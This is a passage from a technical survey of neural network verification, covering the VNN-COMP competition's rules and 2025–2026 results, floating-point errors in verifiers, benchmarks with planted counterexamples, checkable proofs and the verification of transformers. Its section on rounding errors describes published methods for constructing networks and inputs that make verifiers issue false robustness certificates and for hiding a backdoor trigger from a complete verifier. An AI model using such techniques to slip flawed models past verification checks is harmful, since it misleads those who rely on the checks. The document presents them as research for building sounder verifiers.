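Other work changed the noise. The basic theorem assumes the same σ for the original and the attacked picture, so a program can't simply choose the best σ for each input. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) sought to let the noise level vary between pictures, and *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) studied asymmetric noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aimed to reduce the computation needed for certification, and *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing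 on Feasible Sets* (2026) continued the theoretical work. Other researchers adapted smoothing to text and prompts.

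## The VNN-COMP verification competition, 2020 to 2026

Many papers on neural network verification test a new verifier on problems that its own developers chose. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) makes comparison fairer by running many verifiers on the same problems. Each edition has taken place alongside a leading conference on formal methods.

### What the organizers run

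*VNN-COMP 2023 Report* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) defines an instance as a network, a property and a time limit. The network comes in ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, and the property in VNN-LIB, a language designed for writing such properties. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one classifier with 100 pictures to verify.

Anyone may propose a benchmark in the spring, and the competing teams then vote on the proposals. In 2026, benchmarks with votes from at least half the participants formed the regular track, which decided the ranking. The rest formed an extended track, which was scored separately. A benchmark's time limits may total at most six hours, although two of the 2026 benchmarks totaled 11.5 and 15 hours.

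The teams submit their tools in July, and the organizers run them on rented Amazon machines. Each team picks one of three machines that cost about the same: one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, one with 32 and a GPU, or one with 8 and an older GPU.

A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, and the verifier has to decide whether one exists. For the small network used earlier, whose output y should never exceed 2.5, the file would limit x1 and x2 to values between −1 and 1 and require y to be above 2.5. If no input meets these conditions, the answer is "unsat", and the property is proved. Otherwise the answer is "sat", and the verifier must supply such an input. For an image classifier, the file gives a range for every pixel value and requires some rival label to score at least as high as the correct one.

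*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that research on adversarial training has no formal language like VNN-LIB. But VNN-LIB 1.0 lacked a precise syntax, so every team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different files. It also could not express properties involving two networks or two runs of the same network.

Some proposers worked around these limits by changing the network. The LinearizeNN benchmark, for example, tests whether an aircraft-taxiing controller stays close to a linear function of its inputs. VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express this comparison between outputs and inputs, so the proposers added connections that copy the inputs to the output.

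VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and supports nonlinear operations and several networks at once. According to Ladner and colleagues, every regular benchmark in 2026 came with a 2.0 version, and the organizers want to use only 2.0 in 2027.

### Scoring

A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if more than about 94% of the guesses are right. In 2026, NeuralSAT and nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University, each solved 183 of the 186 collision-avoidance instances. NeuralSAT earned 1,830 points, but nnenum earned 1,680 because it also gave one wrong answer.

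The organizers then convert the points on each benchmark to a score. The best tool gets 100, the others are scored in proportion to their points, and a negative total counts as zero. Every benchmark has the same weight. The smallest regular benchmark in 2026 had 12 instances and the largest had 1,080, so one instance in the smallest counted as much as 90 in the largest.

This conversion also limits the points a tool can lose through errors to 100 per benchmark, which can still change the ranking. NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones on safeNLP, a text-classification benchmark, and scored zero there. If the wrong answers had been timeouts, it would have scored 89.2 on that benchmark and finished third overall instead of fourth, by about one point.

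The scoring rules have changed. According to the *VNN-COMP 2021 Report* (2021), a counterexample that year earned the full 10 points only if random tests and simple attacks had failed to find one. In 2025, the organizers dropped the bonus for speed that earlier competitions had given.

### Participation and winners

The 2020 event did not rank the verifiers. SAIL (2020), a research group at Imperial College London that entered two verifiers, described the event's main purpose as standardising and sharing benchmarks. Most of the networks in that year's VNN-COMP collection were MNIST classifiers. The competition adopted standard file formats in 2021.

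| Year | Teams | Benchmarks | Largest network (parameters) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | mostly MNIST, some CIFAR | – | no ranking |
| 2021 | 12 | – | – | α,β-CROWN |
| 2022 | 11 | 12 scored | 138 million | α,β-CROWN |
| 2023 | 7 | 10 scored, 4 unscored | 138 million | α,β-CROWN |
| 2024 | 8 | 12 regular, 8 extended | 138 million | α,β-CROWN |
| 2025 | 7 | 16 regular, 9 extended | 138 million | α,β-CROWN |
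| 2026 | 11 | 24 regular, 6 extended | 138 million | α,β-CROWN |

An eighth team entered in 2025 but withdrew during the evaluation.

α,β-CROWN has won every ranked competition, but the tools behind it have changed. On the VNN-COMP results page for 2022, MN-BaB is second and VeriNet third, and neither tool competed in 2025 or 2026.

The number of teams fell from twelve in 2021 to seven in 2023 and recovered to eleven in 2026. All seven tools from 2025 returned in 2026 and six new ones joined them, but only two of the new tools, ACT from the University of New South Wales and Bright from the University of Kent, came from universities that had not taken part in 2025. Two others came from teams that already had an entry, one is a deliberately simple baseline by one of the organizers, and one is an unfinished program by an unaffiliated researcher.

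### Results in 2025 and 2026

The table gives regular-track results for the tools that competed in both 2025 and 2026, plus Vibecheck. The 2025 figures come from the report by Kaulen and colleagues and use its stricter check on counterexamples. The highest possible score was 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026.

| Tool | Score, 2025 | Instances solved, 2025 | Score, 2026 | Instances solved, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
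| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 2,575 | 2344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 2,092 | 1813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 2,437 | 1725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 1149.5 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 1055.5 | 1,776 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 489.3 | 1,378 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 450.8 | 559 |

In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the 3,373 regular instances, including every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. It scored below 100 on only three benchmarks. It lost the most points on a vision-transformer benchmark, where ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances and no other tool found a counterexample. α,β-CROWN solved 123 of those instances, so it scored 61.5.

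All 25 benchmarks from 2025 returned in 2026, some in new versions, and proposers added five. One of the five, Challenging Certified Training, addresses the verification bottleneck for networks trained for certification. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 images. For a wide CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, it timed out on 14% of the images.

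For each network, Kaulen then selected ten pictures: two that had taken less than 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100, three that had taken 100 to 1,000, and three that had timed out. Of these 60 instances, α,β-CROWN solved 38 in the competition, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. The earlier run had solved 42 of them with a longer time limit, so α,β-CROWN's 38 is not evidence that verifiers have overcome the bottleneck.

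### How Vibecheck was built

Vibecheck's second place is the most surprising result of 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote the code from their instructions. It gave no wrong answers and solved 98% as many regular instances as α,β-CROWN, which a large team has developed for years. Wehbe and Bak also worked on nnenum, a conventionally developed verifier that finished eleventh with 58 wrong answers.

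Most of Vibecheck's methods were already published. It combines bound propagation, α-CROWN-style tuning of slopes, mixed-integer programming and two more precise ways of representing sets of values. Its developers describe only the GPU solver for splitting cases as "maybe new". They knew the competition well, since Bak is an organizer and has proposed several of the benchmarks. Vibecheck therefore shows that two experts with a coding agent can quickly build a verifier nearly as good as the best one, but it is weaker evidence that AI has improved the underlying methods.

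On one new benchmark, a set of collision-avoidance problems, it solved 38 of 50 instances, while α,β-CROWN solved all 50. On three other new benchmarks, it matched α,β-CROWN or solved one fewer instance.

### Why the leading tools became alike

SAIL's two verifiers in 2020 were VENUS, which relied on mixed-integer programming, and VeriNet, which relied on a form of bound propagation. SAIL reported that both were among the best on several benchmarks. By 2025, Kaulen and colleagues concluded that the best tools were converging on GPU bound propagation with branch and bound. PyRAT ran on the machine without a GPU in 2025 and switched to a GPU machine in 2026.

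The time limits favour this fast design, since many image instances allow only 100 seconds.

Supporting many kinds of network also raises a tool's total score, because a tool scores zero on any benchmark it can't handle. Linear bounds work for many types of layer, so a verifier based on them can enter nearly every benchmark. Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, and entered 11 of the 24 regular benchmarks. It averaged 91 on those but finished seventh overall, while PyRAT averaged 76 over all 24 and finished third.

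Teams can also copy the leading methods, because they are public. Bright implements the published bounds of DeepPoly, α-CROWN and β-CROWN. SuperSimple, the organizer's baseline, uses the library that α,β-CROWN is built on.

The convergence is not complete. A GPU matters less for networks with few inputs. Nine tools, including nnenum, which ran without a GPU, solved all 60 instances of LinearizeNN, whose network has four inputs. α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming for some small networks.

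### Verifying a network with 138 million parameters

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Stanley Bak proposed it as a benchmark in 2022 to test how far verifiers can scale. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all of the benchmark's 18 properties, Vibecheck proved 16, PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each, and no other tool solved any.

These results do not mean that verifiers can routinely certify networks of this size. Some properties allow only one pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 pixel values. VGG-16's first layer applies 3-by-3-pixel filters, so changing one pixel can affect at most 576 of that layer's 3.2 million outputs. Almost every ReLU there then stays either active or inactive, which leaves the verifier few ReLUs to split into separate cases.

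The properties also differ widely in running time. α,β-CROWN proved fifteen of them in 9 to 26 seconds each, the same fifteen that PyRAT and NeuralSAT solved. The other three took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds, close to the average limit of 1,200. They probably allow changes to many more pixels, but Ladner and colleagues do not list how many pixels each property allows to change or by how much. Eighteen selected properties also cannot establish a certified accuracy.

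The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty in other image benchmarks too. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results in 2026.

| Benchmark | Parameters, largest network | Input values | Instances | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| cGAN | 68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| MetaRoom | 7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
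| CIFAR-100 | 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 1.8 million | up to 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CORA | 1.1 million | up to 3,072 | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |

The cGAN networks generate a road scene and estimate the distance to a vehicle in it. They are large, but the image depends on only five numbers. MetaRoom tests whether a classifier still recognizes an object when the camera moves, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre.

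The traffic-sign networks restrict many of their values to −1 and 1. The largest has about 1% as many parameters as VGG-16, but no tool proved any property of these networks, mainly because most of the properties are false. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45.

### What the competition can measure

VNN-COMP results are useful for comparing tools run on the same problems in the same year. They are much less informative about how well verifiers work on new problems or how fast verifiers are improving.

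One reason is that teams can tune their tools, since they know the networks and the type of property in advance and may use different settings for each benchmark. They usually can't prepare for a particular image, because the organizers run instances that the teams have not seen. On the VNN-COMP website, the organizers ask benchmark proposers for a program that generates new instances from a random seed.

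NeuralSAT, which runs without such tuning, still solved 78% of the regular instances in 2026, a rough indication of how much the tuning matters. SuperSimple, which was meant to show what a non-expert could achieve, solved 46%. It runs a standard attack and then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without splitting any cases.

SuperSimple's results also show that counterexamples are easier to get than proofs. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. On MalBeWare, a malware-classification benchmark, it solved 149 of 150 instances, so that benchmark now barely distinguishes good verifiers from simple ones.

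Competitors also propose many of the benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues credit seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 to the α,β-CROWN team, some with outside collaborators. This could favour problems that suit α,β-CROWN, but it doesn't explain the tool's victory, because on the other 17 benchmarks α,β-CROWN scored the full 1,700 points and Vibecheck scored about 1,632. α,β-CROWN lost points on three benchmarks, all proposed by its own team.

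The share of instances solved is a poor guide to performance on ordinary inputs, because proposers often choose difficult instances. For CIFAR-100, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. SuperSimple therefore proved no instance robust on this benchmark, although it found all 33 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found. On the certified-training benchmark, α,β-CROWN left 37% of the selected instances unsolved, compared with 5% of the full test sets in the earlier run with a longer time limit.

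Benchmark proposers have reason to avoid easy instances, which don't distinguish the tools. Relusplitter, a benchmark from the NeuralSAT team, rewrites networks from old problems to make them harder to verify. Each rewritten network computes the same function but has more undecided ReLUs.

Comparing results between years is even harder, because the benchmarks, instances and rules all change and each score depends on that year's best tool. If every verifier solved twice as many instances, the scores would stay the same. The 2025 and 2026 reports suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

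A verifier can fall in rank without getting worse. NeuralSAT dropped from second place in 2025 to fourth in 2026, but both reports list the same version of its code. If the listed version is correct, the drop came entirely from new competitors, different benchmarks and stricter checks on counterexamples.

The collision-avoidance benchmark is the closest thing to a fixed test, because it uses the ten properties from the original Reluplex study. One of these properties took Reluplex about 110 hours in 2017. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. At that limit, checking one property on all 45 networks takes at most 87 minutes. Faster hardware accounts for part of the speedup, and results on networks with five inputs and 300 ReLUs are weak evidence of how the tools perform on image classifiers.

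The scoring also penalizes a wrong "unsat" answer only when another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox samples inputs and can answer "unsat" without a proof, but it scored 100 on two regular benchmarks in 2026. On VGG-16, where all 18 properties were true, a program that always answered "unsat" would have tied for first place.

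## Errors in verifiers and proofs that can be checked

A verifier based on a correct theorem can still certify a network that has an adversarial example. The theorems assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round their results when running both the network and the verifier. Developers also make mistakes when writing verifiers, which are large programs.

### Rounding errors

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the numbers it can store near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different programs and processors add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different scores on different machines.

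Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned these differences into false certificates. They attacked MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, using networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their method starts with a picture that the verifier certifies and has three steps:

1. Darken the picture until it is only just robust, so that the verifier certifies it but not a version that is very slightly darker.
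2. Use the verifier to find the input in the ball where the correct label's margin is smallest. This margin is positive but almost zero.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of that input, without leaving the ball, and keep the changes that lower the margin until the label changes.

Jia and Rinard tried five ways of computing the network's convolution layers, two on CPUs and three on GPUs. For each, they found adversarial examples that the verifier had ruled out. They also proved that nearly every network has images on which it is only barely robust. As one moves from an image where the network is robust to one with a different label, the smallest margin in the ball of allowed perturbations changes continuously from positive to negative, so somewhere it is positive but arbitrarily close to zero.

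An ordinary photograph is unlikely to have a worst-case margin that close to zero, so rounding should rarely invalidate its certificate. The risk is greater when an attacker can choose the original picture, and greater still when the attacker supplies the network. Jia and Rinard constructed a network for which CROWN gave wrong results, and pointed out that someone could submit such a network to a company that uses a verifier to screen models. Zombori and colleagues (*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, 2021) designed networks that were far less robust than a complete verifier calculated. They used the same method to hide a backdoor, a trigger that makes the network misbehave, inside an ordinary network. They found that small random changes to the weights stopped this attack, but they expected that others were possible.

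Rounding affects randomized smoothing too. The proof assumes that the noisy copies of two nearby pictures overlap so much that no base classifier can reliably tell them apart. In floating point, the last digits of a noisy pixel value can reveal which picture it came from. Voráček and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, used this to construct false certificates and proposed a sound version of smoothing that runs at about the same speed.

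One way to fix bound propagation is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that rounding can only loosen the bounds. Jia and Rinard note that some verifiers already did this for networks that compute each layer in the most direct way. Faster methods of computing convolutions round differently and need their own analysis. Networks that compute with integers avoid the problem.

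These repairs are hard to combine with speed. Exact mixed-integer solvers exist, but by 2020 no one had applied them to neural networks because they were too slow. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness only when it runs on a CPU, but in 2026 they entered it in a competition on a GPU machine.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Programming mistakes can cause much larger errors than rounding. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the competition's vision-transformer benchmark. No other tool found a counterexample, partly because the benchmark's designers had removed instances that a standard attack could solve. The organizers later traced Marabou's false results to problems with an external solver.

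*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers for such mistakes. It uses 26 small trained networks that contain 206 hidden counterexamples in total. A verifier has a bug if it reports a proof for an instance with one of these counterexamples.

For each network, they generated 20 random inputs with random labels. For ten of these inputs, they chose a point near the edge of the ball around the input and trained the network to give that point the wrong label. They also used adversarial training to make the network give the right label at the points an attack reached. They aimed for the wrong label to score only about 0.01 higher than the right one, because a larger margin made the counterexample easier to find. After training, they discarded every counterexample found by AutoAttack or by another strong attack that used 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. On two networks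 they examined, the hidden counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 away from a correctly labelled input. The other ten inputs have no planted counterexample, so a developer can't assume that every property is false.

The test exposed bugs in three of the four verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces blocks of values with their averages. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, both tools reported proofs for all nine instances when they split on neurons. Both computed their bounds with the library auto_LiRPA, which wrongly treated the distance between neighbouring blocks as always equal to the block size. Because the tools shared this bug, comparing their answers would not have revealed it. The library's developers fixed it after receiving the test cases.

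Marabou's 2023 version gave false proofs for 19 of 20 instances on two vision transformers and for all ten on a network with tanh units. Its developers suspected a problem in how it used Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown. PyRAT and Marabou's 2024 version gave no false proofs, though neither could run on the transformers. A tool can also avoid false proofs by timing out. On the simplest group of convolutional networks, PyRAT proved only 25% of the instances without a planted counterexample.

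SAT ReLU, a benchmark by Edoardo Manino, tests verifiers on both true and false properties. Manino translated 100 random 3-SAT puzzles, half of which have a solution, into networks with one hidden layer. A counterexample to the property corresponds to a solution of the puzzle. The network's second output is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1, which rules out false solutions with inputs such as 0.5.

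In 2025, the sampling-based tool SobolBox gave wrong answers on 33 of the 100 instances. Its developer then stopped it from reporting proofs for networks with true-or-false inputs, and in 2026 it made no errors on this benchmark. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT answered all 100 correctly in both years.

Neither test covers every kind of network. SAT ReLU has only fully connected layers. The competition's version of SoundnessBench adds convolutions but no pooling or attention layers, so it could not have exposed the pooling bug and can't show whether ACT's 200 proofs on the 2026 vision-transformer benchmark are correct. No tool found a counterexample on that benchmark, but none had contradicted Marabou's false proofs in 2023 either. ACT did not enter SoundnessBench, and the organizers counted ten wrong answers from it on other benchmarks. Its transformer proofs therefore need independent confirmation.

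### The dispute over counterexamples

Running a network on a counterexample to check it can give different results on different machines. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told the competition's participants that some inputs violated a property on one machine and not on another. The organizers therefore published two sets of results. One accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property on their machine with no error allowed, and the other allowed an error of 0.000001.

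The choice greatly changed the number of wrong or unsupported answers on the regular track. The table is based on results from Kaulen and colleagues.

| Tool | Zero tolerance | Tolerance of 0.000001 | Source of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | safeNLP |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | MetaRoom |

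The strict check sometimes gave points for contradictory answers. All 50 SoundnessBench properties were false that year, and α,β-CROWN earned points for counterexamples to all of them, but NeuralSAT still earned points for 12 proofs there and CORA for 18. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported 190 proofs for 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN found 29 counterexamples, so the two tools must have disagreed on at least 19. NNV scored 100 on that benchmark under the strict check and zero with the tolerance. Its developers say that on larger networks it can use a method with only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the false proofs. The choice of check changed only fifth and sixth place in the overall ranking.

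A tolerance can make a true property appear false. In the small network used earlier, y is at most 2, so it never reaches 2.00005. But a checker with a tolerance of 0.0001 would accept x1 = x2 = 1, where y = 2, as a counterexample.

Ladner and colleagues describe the compromise that the organizers adopted in 2026. A counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organizers then run the network on a CPU with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and treat the result in one of three ways:

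- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns full points, and any tool that reported a proof takes the penalty for a wrong answer.
- If the output comes within 0.0001 of violating the property, the counterexample still earns full points, but tools that reported a proof lose nothing.
- Otherwise the counterexample is wrong, and the tool that submitted it takes the penalty.

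When a counterexample is borderline, the tool that reported it and the tool that claimed a proof can both earn full points. The first may have found a real violation on its own hardware, and the second may have a proof that is valid in exact arithmetic. The organizers can't tell which tool is right from one run with rounding errors. But a tool loses no points for a false proof if every counterexample the other tools find is borderline.

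The number of wrong answers is also a poor measure of how many false proofs a tool gives, because it includes invalid counterexamples. Agate, an unfinished verifier, gave 955 of the 1,135 wrong answers in 2026. Its developer attributes the invalid counterexamples among them to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out. NeuralSAT's 86 wrong answers on safeNLP may also have been mostly invalid counterexamples. The same version of NeuralSAT had none on that benchmark in 2025, when the checks on inputs were looser.

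### What a checkable proof contains

Anyone can check a counterexample that a verifier returns, but when a verifier returns "proved", it usually gives no evidence. A proof-producing verifier also writes its proof to a file, which a separate, much simpler program can check.

For a ReLU network, the file can describe the tree of cases from branch and bound and give a short argument for each final case. The argument relies on Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply them by suitable nonnegative numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction, such as 2.5 ≤ 2.

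Take the property that y never exceeds 2.5 in the small network, and the case where x1 + x2 is negative. A counterexample would have to satisfy

y > 2.5, y = h1 + h2, h1 = 0, h2 ≤ ½x1 − ½x2 + 1, x1 ≤ 1, −x2 ≤ 1.

If we multiply each of the last two inequalities by ½ and add them to the three before them, we get y ≤ 2, which contradicts y > 2.5. The proof file only needs to record the case and the multipliers.

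The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, that each inequality follows from the network or the case, and that the multipliers produce a contradiction. It also needs a proof of the limits −2 and 2 that the inequality for h2 uses. It doesn't have to search for good splits or multipliers, so it can be a short program, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. A checker with a correct rule for average pooling would have rejected the false proofs that the auto_LiRPA bug caused.

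Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added proofs of this kind to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. On the collision-avoidance networks, Marabou produced proofs in almost all cases, and doing so slowed it only slightly. Zhou and colleagues object that such proofs work only with a particular verifier, so the proofs can't be used to test most other tools.

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) addresses this objection with a proof format that different verifiers can use. Each proof records the tree of ReLU modes, and the checker must itself prove that each final case contains no counterexample. The files are smaller than they would be if they stored all the multipliers, but the checker has to do more work.

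The size of a proof depends mainly on the number of cases. For the collision-avoidance property that took Reluplex 1.5 million splits, a proof with 300 eight-byte multipliers per final case, one per neuron, would take up about 3.6 gigabytes. Tighter bounds shorten proofs by reducing the number of cases, but the checker must then also verify whatever tightened the bounds, such as a cutting plane.

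Verifiers that simplify a network before analyzing it need an additional proof. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) use one proof to show that the simplified network has the property and another to show that this result carries over to the original network.

Proofs can also speed up the search. *PICID: Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification*, by Isac and colleagues, presents a way to learn clauses from the proofs of finished cases. FMCAD, a conference on formal methods, lists it among the accepted papers for 2026. In the small example, the contradiction depends on h1 being inactive but not on whether h2 is, so a verifier that had split on both neurons could rule out every case with h1 inactive at once.

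The competition does not yet require proofs, though Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal. Requiring them would catch many programming mistakes, but even a proof checked in exact arithmetic covers only an ideal network without rounding errors. To cover the program that runs the network, the proof's inequalities must also allow for that program's rounding errors.

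## Verifying transformers and text classifiers

Language models are transformers, networks in which the parts of an input influence one another through a step called attention. Attention is harder to bound than a layer of ReLUs. It is also less clear for text than for pictures which inputs a certificate should cover, because two sentences with the same meaning can use entirely different words.

### Why attention is hard to bound

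A transformer splits its input into tokens and represents each one by a list of numbers. In a text the tokens are words or parts of words, and in a picture they are square patches. An attention layer uses ordinary weighted sums to compute three new lists for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the layer multiplies its query by the key of each token j, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score sj. It then computes

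weight of token j = exp(sj) / Σ exp(sk), output = Σ (weight of token j) · (value of token j).

A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values.

A ReLU network multiplies uncertain numbers only by fixed weights. Attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, because the query and the key both depend on the input. Suppose x lies between lx and ux, and y between ly and uy. Neither (x − lx)(y − ly) nor (ux − x)(y − ly) can be negative, so

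ly·x + lx·y − lx·ly ≤ xy ≤ ly·x + ux·y − ux·ly.

A verifier can use these linear bounds in the same backward calculation as the ReLU bounds, but they are often loose. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the bounds on their product at x = y = 0 are −1 and 1, a gap of 2. For a ReLU with the same input range, the gap at zero is 0.5. Doubling the input ranges doubles the ReLU's gap but quadruples the product's. Attention is therefore fairly easy to bound for tiny input changes, but the bounds loosen quickly as the radius grows.

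Bounds on softmax lose precision in another way. If two tokens have scores between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts each exponential between 0.37 and 2.72 and their sum between 0.74 and 5.44. Dividing one interval by the other gives an upper limit of 3.7 for a weight, though no weight can exceed 1. Writing the first weight as 1/(1 + exp(s2 − s1)) gives the correct range, 0.12 to 0.88. But separate limits on the two weights ignore that they add up to 1. If both tokens have a value of 1, the output is always 1, while the separate limits allow anything from 0.24 to 1.76. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) provides an exact calculation for softmax when each score has its own limits, for use in verifiers.

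Many transformers also use layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Both values depend on the input. If a verifier can show only that the standard deviation lies between 0.5 and 2, the division may halve or double the numbers. Batch normalization avoids this problem because its mean and standard deviation stay fixed after training, which makes it a linear step.

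As in other networks, these errors accumulate from layer to layer.

### Better relaxations and more general splitting

In 2020, Zhouxing Shi and others built a verifier for transformers that used linear bounds on products xy, chosen to have the smallest average gap over the ranges of x and y. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* that two lower bounds and two upper bounds are equally good by this measure. Any mixture of the two choices is also a valid bound, and their newer method tunes the proportions to improve the final bound, as α-CROWN does with ReLU slopes.

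*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, a verifier based on zonotopes. A zonotope represents each value as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Because the unknowns are shared, the verifier can track which values depend on the same part of the input. Suppose x equals an unknown e, and the network computes x·x. The linear bounds for a product of two separate numbers allow −1 at x = 0. With a zonotope, a verifier can recognize the square and replace it with ½ + ½e′, where e′ is a new unknown. This gives the correct range of 0 to 1. DeepT also extended zonotopes to input changes measured in norms other than ℓ∞, such as ℓ1.

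Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) point out in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* that zonotopes are still imprecise for softmax. They use more flexible sets that include linear constraints and binary variables, and try to avoid the slow mixed-integer solvers that such sets normally require.

Another option is to change the network. In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied transformers that use sparsemax, a substitute for softmax without exponentials. This let them compute exact robustness with a mixed-integer program that allows products of variables. On a lane-departure warning task, the transformers were not necessarily more robust than simpler networks.

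GenBaB, a 2024 method by Shi and colleagues, extends branch and bound beyond ReLUs. Verifiers always split a ReLU at zero, but products and exponentials have no such natural point. GenBaB therefore calculates in advance which split leaves the smallest total gap between the upper and lower bounds for many possible ranges, and stores the results in a lookup table. This took about 12 minutes for a vision transformer, which classifies pictures, and is needed only once per network. To decide which neuron to split, GenBaB reuses linear bounds from the initial calculation to estimate how much each split would help.

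Splitting also helps less with a product than with a ReLU. If x and y lie between −1 and 1, splitting the range of x at zero halves the gap at the centre of each part. Further splits shrink the gap but never remove it.

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 on vision transformers with one or two layers, trained on adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 images. The table shows how many images each method verified with a limit of 300 seconds per image. Heads are attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer.

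| Method | 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 layer, 6 heads | 2 layers, 3 heads | 2 layers, 6 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepT | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN without splitting | 1 | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Splitting ReLUs only | 47 | 70 | 63 | 55 |
| GenBaB | 49 | 72 | 65 | 56 |
| Pictures tested | 67 | 92 | 72 | 69 |

Splitting raised the number of verified pictures from 22 to 242 out of 300, but splitting ReLUs alone raised it to 235. Most of the improvement therefore came from the ReLUs in the transformers' other layers, not from better handling of attention. General splitting mattered more for networks that use sine functions. On one of them, it raised the number of verified pictures from 4 to 60 out of 100. DeepT's totals are low partly because Shi and colleagues had removed every picture that plain CROWN could verify.

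### The size of transformers that verifiers can handle

The vision-transformer benchmark in VNN-COMP comes from the same line of work. Its two networks have two and three layers, three heads each, and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. According to Ladner and colleagues, the proposers kept the networks small and replaced layer normalization with batch normalization because transformers are difficult to verify. The networks classify only about 60% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 123 of 200 instances, each with a perturbation radius of 1/255 and a time limit of 100 seconds. The proposers had excluded the easiest images.

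A language model with 8 billion parameters is about 100,000 times larger than these networks, and it also handles longer inputs. The benchmark's networks divide a picture into 4 or 16 patches, so each head computes at most a few hundred attention scores. Each head of a language model compares a token only with itself and earlier tokens, but it still computes about half a million scores for a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

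The competition's LinearizeNN and cGAN benchmarks also include vision transformers, in networks with at least 203,000 parameters but only four or five inputs. Having so few inputs makes verification easier. Text inputs are much larger, because each token adds hundreds or thousands of numbers.

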